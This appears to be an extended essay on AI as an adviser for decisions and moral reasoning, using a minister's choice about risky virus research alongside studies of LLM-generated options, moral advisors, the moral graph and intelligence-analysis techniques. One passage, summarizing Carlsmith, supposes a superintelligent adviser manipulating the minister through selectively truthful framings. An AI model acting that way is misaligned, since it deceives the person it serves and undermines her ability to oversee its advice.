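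### Options that do tolerably in most futures

Robust decision making tests plans against many simulated futures without needing to know how likely each one is. Most analysis starts with a prediction and then finds the best plan for it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes starting with a plan instead, often the one an organisation already has. Analysts run a computer model many times to find out what distinguishes the futures where the plan works from those where it fails, then look for changes that would let it succeed in more of them. Bankes's *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* recommends using many alternative models at once, along with strategies that adapt, because institutions face changes in their resources and surroundings that nobody can forecast in detail.

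Return to the experts who put the chance of misuse anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Suppose there is a third option, research on a weakened virus, which has a 20 per cent chance of the same useful finding, no risk of a harmful escape, and a loss of only 100 million if somebody misuses the method. The expected values, in millions of pounds, are:

| Option | Misuse 0.1% | Misuse 2% | Misuse 10% | Most it falls short of the best option |
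|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered virus | 49 | 29 | −55 | 90 |
| Weakened virus | 40 | 37 | 26 | 9 |
| Factories | 35 | 35 | 35 | 14 |

The weakened virus is the best choice only if the chance of misuse is between about 1.1 and 3.6 per cent. But it is never much worse than the best option, so the minister can choose it without settling the experts' argument. This helps in a ministry where people would otherwise spend months on the disputed number.

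The method handles deep uncertainty much better than unawareness. The table includes the third option and varies the chance of misuse only because somebody thought of them. A model that left out misuse would show the altered virus doing well in every future. AI could help by quickly writing many different models, as long as they don't all share the same omission.

### Wrong paradigms

Laine expected AI to help least when people have the wrong paradigm, meaning that they think about the whole problem in the wrong terms. A ministry that sorts every proposal into "research" or "weapons" makes this mistake, and simulating its decisions more often will only repeat it. Somebody has to find better terms, and many others have to care enough to adopt them.

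Laine pointed out in 2024 that millions of people were using language models and none had reported a breakthrough that came mainly from the model. That was fair evidence about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. His argument about caring remains more convincing. People often abandon a bad theory because they get tired of patching it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had to keep adding small circles to the planets' paths and then do the calculations by hand. If an assistant had added the circles for them, they might have kept the theory longer. With AI, fewer people might also see the awkward cases. If an assistant files every borderline proposal under "research" with a note of the exception, no official will read enough of them to suspect that the categories are wrong.

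Laine suggested keeping simplicity and elegance as values in science and passing them on to AI systems. A ministry could simply have the assistant count its exceptions, so that officials see when the number starts to grow.

### Whether models find useful options

The most direct evidence on new options comes from *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (June 2026). Choi, Yang and colleagues collected 307 two-option dilemmas, basing 156 on film plots and 151 on situations an AI system might face. They then added two alternatives to each dilemma. One is a compromise, which uses a definite rule to keep at least one important aim from each side. The other is a reframing, which changes the conflict itself by bringing in a new principle, a person nobody had considered, or a different timescale or institution. For the minister, funding the research but restricting who can read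 the method would be a compromise, while asking an international body to decide on all such experiments would be a reframing.

Extra options made a large difference to what people chose. Across 1,535 human answers, five for each dilemma, people picked one of the two added alternatives about 61 per cent of the time. Fifteen language models also often picked them, but their choices depended heavily on who had written the alternatives. The models picked human-written alternatives 41 per cent of the time and those written by OpenAI's GPT-5 82 per cent of the time, whereas people picked them 60 and 62 per cent of the time. The human and GPT-5 alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so the dilemmas themselves may explain part of the gap. But if models do favour options written in their own style, a ministry shouldn't use one model to propose options and another to choose among them.

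To compare quality, the researchers had graduate students and people with graduate degrees write alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and gave models the same task. Evaluators then compared the human answers with those of three models on 100 cases. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each source won against the others.

| Written by | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
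|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

All three models clearly beat the human writers overall. Their lead was smaller on feasibility, and when the answer was a reframed alternative, GPT-5 only matched the human writers on feasibility and Qwen did worse. So the ideas evaluators liked most were not always the most likely to work. Experts who scored the answers against checklists also rated the models higher on nearly everything. On whether a reframed alternative really changed the terms of the conflict, GPT-5 scored 90 out of 100 and the human writers scored 60.

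These results are encouraging, and stronger models have appeared since. But the human writers were not specialists in the situations they wrote about, each answer was at most about 25 words long, and nobody tried out the ideas. Choi and colleagues also told the models to look for an alternative and described what kind they wanted. An official who doesn't suspect anything is missing won't give that instruction. The study doesn't test whether a model would suggest an alternative unasked, or whether models can spot missing consequences, which was the minister's problem in the first table.

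Adding options can also change which values a choice reflects. In the dilemmas based on films, the share of human choices that reflected freedom fell by 0.8 percentage points when the alternatives were added. For GPT-5 it fell by 7.1 points, and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.5. An adviser that only suggests options may still move a decision away from something the minister cares about.

*A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect limits. It treats a chatbot as an easy way to find answers that somebody has already made public. The model assumes that chatbots have been trained on more information than any person has seen but are worse at extrapolating, so they should do better than people on common problems and worse on rare ones. This is a theoretical model, not an experiment, and its author describes it as a formal version of a common view.

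An adviser confined to published ideas could still find a great deal, because a possibility that one organization has missed has often been listed elsewhere. The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed that mosquitoes spread yellow fever in 1881, the year the French began work on the Panama Canal. An adviser could have warned the canal's hospitals about their bowls of standing water, where mosquitoes bred, if it had read Finlay's work and taken seriously a theory that most doctors rejected. But it could not have found a description of AIDS in 1975, because no medical journal had published one.

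### Too many alarms

A language model can produce possibilities much faster than officials can check them. Suppose an adviser considers 1,000 things that might be missing from the minister's list, of which two matter. If it flags 90 per cent of those that matter and only 5 per cent of those that don't, which would be impressive, it will still flag about 52 on average, of which fewer than two matter. Officials who investigate the first twenty and find nothing may well ignore the rest.

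An adviser can cut the number of possibilities it reports by asking whether each one could change the decision. In the first table, adding a new loss of 10 million to the research would make the factories the better choice only if the loss had a probability above 25 per cent, so the adviser needn't mention losses of that size that are less likely. For a loss of 1,000 million, the threshold is 1.4 per cent. This filter works well for ordinary problems but badly for catastrophes. If the loss were a million million pounds, a probability of about one in 67,000 would reverse the choice, and hardly anyone can say with confidence that a strange new danger is less likely than that. The adviser would have to report nearly every catastrophe it could imagine, and the minister would need some other way to decide which ones to investigate.

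## Clarifying values and doing philosophy with AI

Suppose the minister now has a complete list of options and a good probability for every outcome. She still has to decide how much each outcome matters, and more facts won't settle that. Two of her officials agree that the virus research would, on average, save 20,000 people and kill 16,000. One recommends it because it saves more people than it kills. The other opposes it because the people it kills never agreed to the risk. They could check the figures for years and still disagree. David Hume argued more generally in the eighteenth century that premises that only describe how things are can't establish what anyone ought to do.

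Facts still matter to moral questions. Lara and Deckers (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that evidence can't fully verify a moral judgment, but it can refute one that rests on a false premise. If the first official supported the research because he thought only laboratory staff could catch the virus, evidence that it spreads would remove his reason. But the research might still be justified for other reasons.

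### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a method for improving priorities that doesn't require a decisive fact. A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases, and when they conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of. She continues until the two agree. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, distinguish a narrow version, in which she makes her views coherent within one moral outlook, from a wide version, in which she also weighs that outlook against its rivals.

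An AI adviser could take the minister through this. She starts with the principle that she should do whatever saves the most lives on average, and the adviser works out what it implies. Two billion people live in countries that would get the vaccine early, and the research would cut each one's chance of dying of influenza by 10 in a million, saving 20,000 lives. A possible escape would add 2 in a million to the risk for each of the world's eight billion people, causing 16,000 deaths. On her principle, she should fund the research.

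She feels uneasy about this, so the adviser asks whether the ministry could force a hundred people into a medical trial that would kill one of them and save thousands of others. She is sure it couldn't. She replaces her principle with a stricter one, that the state must never expose people to a risk of death without their consent. The adviser replies that ambulances do this to pedestrians whenever they speed through a town, and she is equally sure that this is acceptable.

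The adviser then lists differences between the two cases, and one seems right to her. A fast ambulance service makes every resident safer overall, while the trial sacrifices some people for others. Her third principle is that the state may impose a risk only if nobody's total risk rises as a result. The research fails this test because six billion people would face the extra 2 in a million risk and get no early vaccine. It might pass if her country promised to share the vaccine, a condition she hadn't considered.

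The new principle also rules out a hospital incinerator she approved last year in a district whose residents use a different hospital. This time she trusts the principle more than her earlier judgment and decides she was wrong to approve the incinerator.

So far, the equilibrium is narrow. To widen it, the adviser presents the minister with the strongest utilitarian objection, that her principle forbids a policy that would save a net 4,000 lives. She might keep the principle anyway, or relax it to allow very small increases in risk. A minister more confident in counting lives might instead have accepted the forced trial and kept the first principle.

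The minister made every decision here, but the adviser chose which cases she considered. She might have kept her first principle if the adviser had started with five stories about people who died because officials were too cautious.

### Designs for a moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu designed their artificial moral advisor for people who know roughly what they value but can't work out what those values require. For example, a shopper who cares about hens may not have time to investigate which eggs are free-range. She can state her moral criteria directly or let the software infer them from her answers about particular cases. The software then gathers the relevant facts, compares her options with her criteria, and either recommends the one that fits best or ranks them all. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

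The design is based on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact, can think about all of them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. The software would share the observer's consistency but take its values from the user. Its answers could still surprise her. If she wanted to do as much good as possible, it might recommend that she give half her income to charity. She could then decide to give a third instead, or decide that she doesn't accept such a demanding theory.

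The obvious danger is that the software would serve a psychopath just as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts set basic limits, such as a refusal to advise on killing or stealing, and they accept that these limits would give the wrong result in rare cases. That compromise seems reasonable for someone choosing a restaurant, but the limits would be harder to apply to the minister, since most of her policies prevent some deaths and cause others.

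She would also have trouble supplying the input, because the software needs an exact trade-off between saving lives and consent, which is what she wanted help with. If she only ranks saving lives above consent, the software can't determine whether a net gain of 4,000 lives justifies a small risk to six billion people who never agreed to it.

Lara and Deckers think this design leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only accepts or rejects the results. If the software broke down, she might judge no better than before she used it. They also doubt that people would question values that a reliable machine had just applied for them.

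Their alternative is a Socratic assistant that starts without any list of values. The user gives her own answer to a moral problem, along with her reasons, and the assistant questions her. It might ask whether the evidence supports her factual claims, what she means by a word such as "person", or whether her conclusion follows. It can also tell her how philosophers have argued about the issue, and warn her if her view departs sharply from common sense or if she is short of sleep. It mostly offers questions and objections and leaves the final decision to her, though it could also advise her on how to carry that decision out.

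Lara and Deckers mention an early teaching program that worked similarly. It showed students interviews with Dax Cowart, who had terrible burns and wanted to stop his treatment, and with his doctor, lawyer and mother. Every so often, it asked whether the hospital should let him die, then presented information that might change the student's mind.

Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could do more than human teachers to improve people morally only if it strengthened people's ability to decide for themselves. That ability can weaken if people leave their moral decisions to machines.

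A Socratic assistant would be less neutral than its designers intend. If a user appeals to everyone's happiness in one argument and to respect for individuals in another, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. But some philosophers think morality contains several basic principles with nothing above them, so this request favours one side of a debate. *AI moral enhancement* proposes using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. The user would then hear from more than one side, though this wouldn't remove bias.

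### The moral graph

The minister decides for millions of people, so she may want to know their values as well as her own. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a way to collect values from a large group and combine them into a guide for training AI.

In this process, a group of people considers difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A language model interviews each participant about what she would pay attention to when answering one of them. If she begins with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the model asks about choices she has made in her own life. The model then writes each participant a "values card", listing things she pays attention to because she thinks doing so is part of living well, not only as a means to something else.

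Next, the model writes short stories in which a person in a particular situation moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value either clarifies what was important about the old one or balances the old one with other concerns. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the process adds an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation. These arrows form a network called the moral graph.

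Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, to find the best value for a situation. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A. In a simple vote count, A and D would tie with one each. PageRank also counts A's score towards D's, so with the usual settings D gets 47 per cent of the total, A gets 34 and B gets 18.

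In a trial, 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and politics each chose one of three questions: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and one from somebody asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Half finished within 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

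Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the process would find experts without anyone choosing them beforehand. On the abortion question, they looked at participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these women most often expressed, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, and it came up in about 13 of 60 conversations.

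A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, so the participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results. One check would be to show other participants a story in which someone changes in the opposite direction and see whether they approve of that too.

The process also can't resolve every conflict. When two values conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues usually look for a third that both sides consider wiser. They couldn't find one about 4 per cent of the time, and left those conflicts out of the graph. When one side can gain only if the other loses, they suggest voting or using separate models. The minister's problem may be partly of this kind, since some countries would get the vaccine while others would only bear the risk.

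### Automating philosophy

For centuries, people have written about many of the difficulties the minister faces, but she has no time to read all their work. Several essays in the 2024 competition, which AI Impacts summarised, considered how AI could help with philosophy or take it over.

Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a map of the whole philosophical literature. An AI system would place every paper in the PhilPapers database according to what it contributes and which papers it cites, so that readers could see where the main disagreements lie and which objections remain unanswered. Philosophers could then earn recognition for filling real gaps rather than for publishing whatever referees will accept. Maximilian Noichl built a prototype that mapped part of the literature on the philosophy of AI. He saw good reasons to doubt that language models like those of 2024 would soon produce interesting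 philosophy, but thought they could already organise existing work.

Such a map could help the minister find the best objections to her principle about imposed risks. If the system misread a reply, the map might wrongly show an objection as unanswered. But she could have someone read the relevant papers and find the mistake, which is easier than checking a machine's conclusion about what she ought to do.

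Jimmy Alfonso Licon argued that because people have outsourced work for thousands of years, philosophers who want to discover deep truths should help build artificial philosophers that will eventually do it better. This is a good argument for philosophers who mainly want somebody to find the answers, but those who want to understand the answers themselves would still have to follow the reasoning. To outsource the work sensibly, people also need some way to recognise a better philosopher.

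Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel tried to identify a specific ability that language models need for philosophy. They called it cross-context deduction, which roughly means combining premises from different contexts to reach a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, a model might have read in one text that every animal with a certain kind of nerve feels pain, and in another that crabs have such nerves. It would have to conclude that crabs feel pain without a user presenting the two premises together. They thought this was probably the hardest kind of inference for language models, and suggested ways to test and train it.

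David Manley, one of the judges, thought the essay confused several things. It sometimes describes deduction as reasoning from general claims to particular ones, and sometimes as reasoning whose premises guarantee the conclusion. These are different, because "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is certain but moves from the particular to the general, while applying statistics to a single patient moves from the general to the particular but is uncertain. "Context" also has two meanings. For a person it is a subject or a source of information, but for a language model it is the text in front of it, so a person's need to combine subjects doesn't show that a model needs to combine texts.

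Manley also doubted that philosophy is especially deductive. The minister could argue that imposing a risk on people who gain nothing is always wrong, that the research does this, and that it is therefore wrong. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is doubtful. Or she could argue that policies that impose such risks have usually turned out to be wrong, so this one probably is too. That premise is safer, but it doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Either way, the hard part is deciding what to believe about imposed risks, and a model that excels at deduction might be no better at that.

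Jacob Sparks asked what a machine would need to make moral judgments. In his view, a system can make morally correct decisions without reasoning morally. Moral reasoning lets someone step back from her own motives and from any particular description of what she is doing. The minister might describe her choice as "funding science", then realise it is also "exposing strangers to a virus", and ask which description should guide her.

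Sparks saw some promise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding certain behaviour, but thought researchers would have to rethink basic ideas such as reward and value. The difficulty is that a system that simply pursues its reward has no reason to evaluate whether the reward is worth pursuing. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, liked his account of morality but strongly disagreed with what he said about training.

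Lara and Deckers are more pessimistic than Sparks. They think that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity, which computers lack, and that a computer can respond only to features its designers specified in advance. The second claim fits the software of 2019 better than today's language models, which often notice details that nobody specified. Whether moral judgment requires emotion is still an open question, but the answer matters less for a Socratic assistant, whose user can supply the emotional sensitivity, than for a system that acts on its own.

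### Philosophy that falls behind technology

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has long worried that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. Engineers can usually test a new chip or drug, but philosophers get little such feedback. If technology made a century's progress in a decade, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and philosophy only doubled its speed, people would have only twenty years' worth of philosophy to help them with the new moral problems. For example, they might have to decide what they owe to digital minds long before they understood what such minds are.

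Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that once AI systems can do philosophy well, it might move faster than science because it needs almost no laboratories. That speed helps only if somebody can tell good philosophy from bad. Bentham's Bulldog also rates the AI models of the time above most undergraduates but below doctoral students in philosophy.

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) explains why the way AIs do philosophy could affect their safety. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He sees philosophy partly as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people learn what "honest" means from ordinary conversations and then have to decide whether it is honest to let a grieving man talk to a simulation of his wife. AI systems will face many such cases, including some that no human has considered.

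Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants from AI "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, yet people may still care a great deal that AI extends it as they would. Teaching a system to do this would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He expects advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

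He also thinks some writers exaggerate the problem. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. It can ask people when it is unsure, and most philosophical mistakes do limited damage. For example, someone who values life but can't decide whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive probably has little at stake in the answer.

Manipulation is an exception. A superintelligent adviser could find many truthful ways to describe the virus research to the minister and predict which choice each would lead her to make. It would need to distinguish informing her from manipulating her, and she couldn't check its answer if she didn't understand what it was doing. Carlsmith thinks even fairly basic safety requires a superintelligence to extend the concept of manipulation in ways people would endorse. He suggests that developers first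 build systems that reliably don't go rogue, and use them for work that doesn't require such exact agreement with human thinking.

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay argued that if AI systems surpass people at most things but remain poor philosophers, it will probably be too late to stop. The remaining hope would be that the systems noticed they were bad at philosophy and understood why this mattered. Another reader pointed out that "human-like" covers a wide range of views, since humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs. Carlsmith partly anticipates this by accepting that different people would extend the same values differently, so developers have to decide whose philosophy an AI should follow.

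### Whether there are answers to find

An adviser that helps people look for correct answers to moral questions may seem pointless if there are none. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The main argument is that humans already know things they can't verify, such as that stars too far away to observe still exist. Evolution produced this ability as a by-product of selecting for reproduction, so developers who aim directly at good reasoning should do better.

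The analogy is weaker for ethics. Nearly everyone who understands the question about the stars agrees on the answer, which follows from well-tested physics, but careful philosophers still disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reflection may only make a system more consistent, in which case bad starting points would lead to bad conclusions. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

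Consistency is still worth having. Suppose the ministry spends £10 million for each life it saves through laboratory safety, but has turned down vaccination programmes that would save a life for every £100,000. Moving £10 million from laboratory safety to vaccination would lose one life and save a hundred. The minister can see that this is an improvement without knowing what a life is worth, provided she thinks the lives matter equally. But if she believes the state has a special duty to prevent deaths it causes, her spending may be consistent. An adviser should therefore ask her which view she holds before recommending the move.

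A person's values can also become worse as they become more consistent. A man who believes in equality but dislikes immigrants can remove the conflict by giving up his belief in equality. Narrow reflective equilibrium does nothing to prevent this. Wide reflective equilibrium helps somewhat, because it requires him to consider the arguments of people who disagree with him, but he may still reject them.

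Hearing other people's reasons may be useful even when nobody changes their mind. In Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph trial, 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The minister's two officials might still disagree about the virus research after going through the same process. But they would know that their disagreement was about risks to people who never consented, and could look for a version of the research that both could accept, such as one with a promise to share the vaccine.

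## What intelligence analysis shows about structured judgment

For more than twenty years, intelligence agencies have tried to improve judgment by having analysts follow written procedures. Researchers have tested some of these procedures on working analysts, and the results suggest what an AI adviser might gain if its developer asked it to follow them.

### Why agencies adopted fixed procedures

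In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for these agencies, and its *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes a presidential commission's findings on part of the error. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored evidence against his story, and policymakers never heard about the signs that he was lying.

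Many people blame failures like this partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and others had already devised structured analytic techniques, fixed written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning more careful and open to review. In one, analysts write down their key assumptions and question each. In another, two teams argue for rival conclusions. Analysts had mostly treated these techniques as optional, but in 2004 Congress required agencies to use them, and Britain and other countries introduced similar reforms.

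Few people tested structured analytic techniques before intelligence agencies began using them. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues when analysts want to leave a record of what they considered.

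Suppose three people who live near the health minister's laboratory catch an unusual strain of influenza, and the minister asks where it came from. Her officials first list the hypotheses: the virus escaped from the laboratory, it came from local birds, or a traveller brought it. They then list the evidence and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They rate one piece of evidence against all the hypotheses before going on to the next.

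| Evidence | Escape | Birds | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients have a fever and a cough | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three drink in a pub that laboratory technicians use | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them has handled birds | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No laboratory worker reports being ill | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| No other country reports similar cases | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Next, the officials remove evidence that doesn't help them choose. The fever and cough fit an escape perfectly, and an official who already suspects the laboratory may feel that they confirm it. But they fit the other hypotheses equally well. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why this matters. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E:

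P(A | E)/P(B | E) = P(A)/P(B) × P(E | A)/P(E | B)

If E is equally likely under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The officials then add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely, so here the escape and bird hypotheses tie. Next, they check how much the result depends on a few important pieces of evidence. If a technician had hidden an illness, for example, the only rating against an escape would disappear. Finally, they report their conclusions and list future observations that could change them, such as antibodies in the technicians' blood.

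Looking for evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses is good advice, but the scoring rule is harder to defend because it ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose the connection with the pub is six times as likely if the virus escaped than if it came from birds. On the same comparison, the patients' lack of contact with birds is three times as likely, the absence of sick workers is a third as likely, and the news from abroad is equally likely. If the items are independent, the evidence favours an escape over birds by 6 × 3 × 1/3, or six to one.

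The rule also leaves out base rates. If birds have caused twenty such clusters for every one that a laboratory caused, the odds of an escape against birds are 6 to 20. Leaving the traveller aside, the chance of an escape is 23 per cent. The technique gives the officials a tie, when they should still think birds are the more likely source, though by much less than before they saw the evidence.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misreading the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few single facts could refute the claim that a virus escaped from a particular laboratory.

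Analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach opposite conclusions if they use the rating scale differently. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Every analyst rates the first five items −1 each, so A scores −5. An analyst who gives −2 readily gives it to all three of the others, so B scores −6 and the analyst prefers A. One who gives −2 to only two of them scores B at −5, which is a tie. One who saves −2 for near-impossibilities scores B at −3 and prefers B.

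### A trial with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups of 25. One group had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the other could work however it liked.

The problem concerned a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 46, 31, 15 and 8 per cent for the four tribes, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

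Analysts who used the technique were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. Random answers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the results make a substantial benefit unlikely, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 points better with the technique to 11 points worse. The probabilities that analysts gave the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent with the technique and 154 per cent without it.

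The technique did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the group that didn't use the technique. But the technique gave them a poor way of combining the evidence, and those who were better at rating it were no more accurate about the tribes.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined what the same 50 analysts wrote down, so the two papers report the same trial. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Only three used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the untrained group. Fifteen checked how sensitive their conclusions were to a change in the evidence, compared with one untrained analyst. Yet 36 per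 cent of the trained analysts and 33 per cent of the others picked the right tribe, where random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Defenders of the technique can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on a murkier one. Their reply is a good one about weighing evidence, but it doesn't address finding hypotheses. The problem named all four tribes, so the trial couldn't show whether the technique would have made anyone think of a fifth. Prompting people to think of missing hypotheses could be its main benefit for the minister's officials, who once forgot that somebody might misuse a published method.

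The trained analysts failed to follow the steps even though they had just had half a day of instruction and had written directions in front of them. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports that its participants also failed to apply the technique properly. The technique might work if people applied it properly, but an agency benefits from it only to the extent that its staff actually do so.

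### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried two calculations that need no effort from the analysts. The first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100 per cent. For instance, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent would become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. The second averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original.

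This is less impressive than it sounds, because even after the correction the typical analyst did worse than somebody who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25 per cent. Those answers would have been off by between 13 and 14 points. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error, because it brings random answers closer to 25 per cent each. But it steadily improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it couldn't do for random answers, so the analysts did know something that individual mistakes had hidden. Averaging three analysts' answers was enough for most of the gain in accuracy.

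Other simple methods have also worked. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a course in probability judgment that took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of forecasting tournaments. Mandel and colleagues note that analysts' strategic forecasts have tended to be underconfident, and that moving them away from 50 per cent removed much of the error. They also mention a classified prediction market whose forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions, although the researchers had to infer many of the conventional probabilities from the wording of reports.

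The underconfidence is relevant to a 2018 critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, who argued that designers of structured techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. An exercise that makes an overconfident analyst doubt herself may help her, but it will make an underconfident colleague's judgment worse, and agencies don't measure whether they have overcorrected. They also questioned the assumption that splitting a problem into small ratings makes judgment more reliable. Each cell of a matrix requires another judgment, which can add random error. In the minister's table, officials must make fifteen ratings to answer one question.

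### Better-looking reports

Structured analytic techniques may make reports more useful even if they don't make analysts more accurate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study, reviewed 63 documents. The techniques played a visible part in six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers and eight of 20 other documents. The reviewers thought that papers using the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while many of the rest were based on the assumption that current trends would continue.

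A minister could benefit from that wider range. But the reviewers judged the papers without checking whether the predictions came true, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that already suited them. Artner and colleagues call the review a pilot and draw no firm conclusions from it. The earlier experiments they list had mixed results. In one pair, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other. Studies found that appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view sometimes made people more confident in what they already thought.

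In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the techniques are worth using even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that colleagues can review and learn from. This is the best argument for them, but it depends on the record reflecting how analysts reached their conclusions. In the trial, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Anyone reviewing those matrices would have been checking reasoning that the analysts hadn't relied on.

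### Rating the reasoning

American intelligence agencies assess reports against Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. Among other things, analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. Accuracy is also a standard, but Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' regular evaluations didn't try to assess it.

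In 2019, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people can apply such standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but scores averaged across groups of raters were reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report.

A standard formula shows why a few more raters make such a difference. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between reports, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

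kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of fifteen has a reliability of 0.91. A ministry that asked one senior official to review each draft would therefore get ratings that depended heavily on that official's tastes. But raters can agree and still reward the wrong thing. Fifteen readers might agree that a report based on Curveball's story was clear and logical, because they could not detect his lies from the argument alone.

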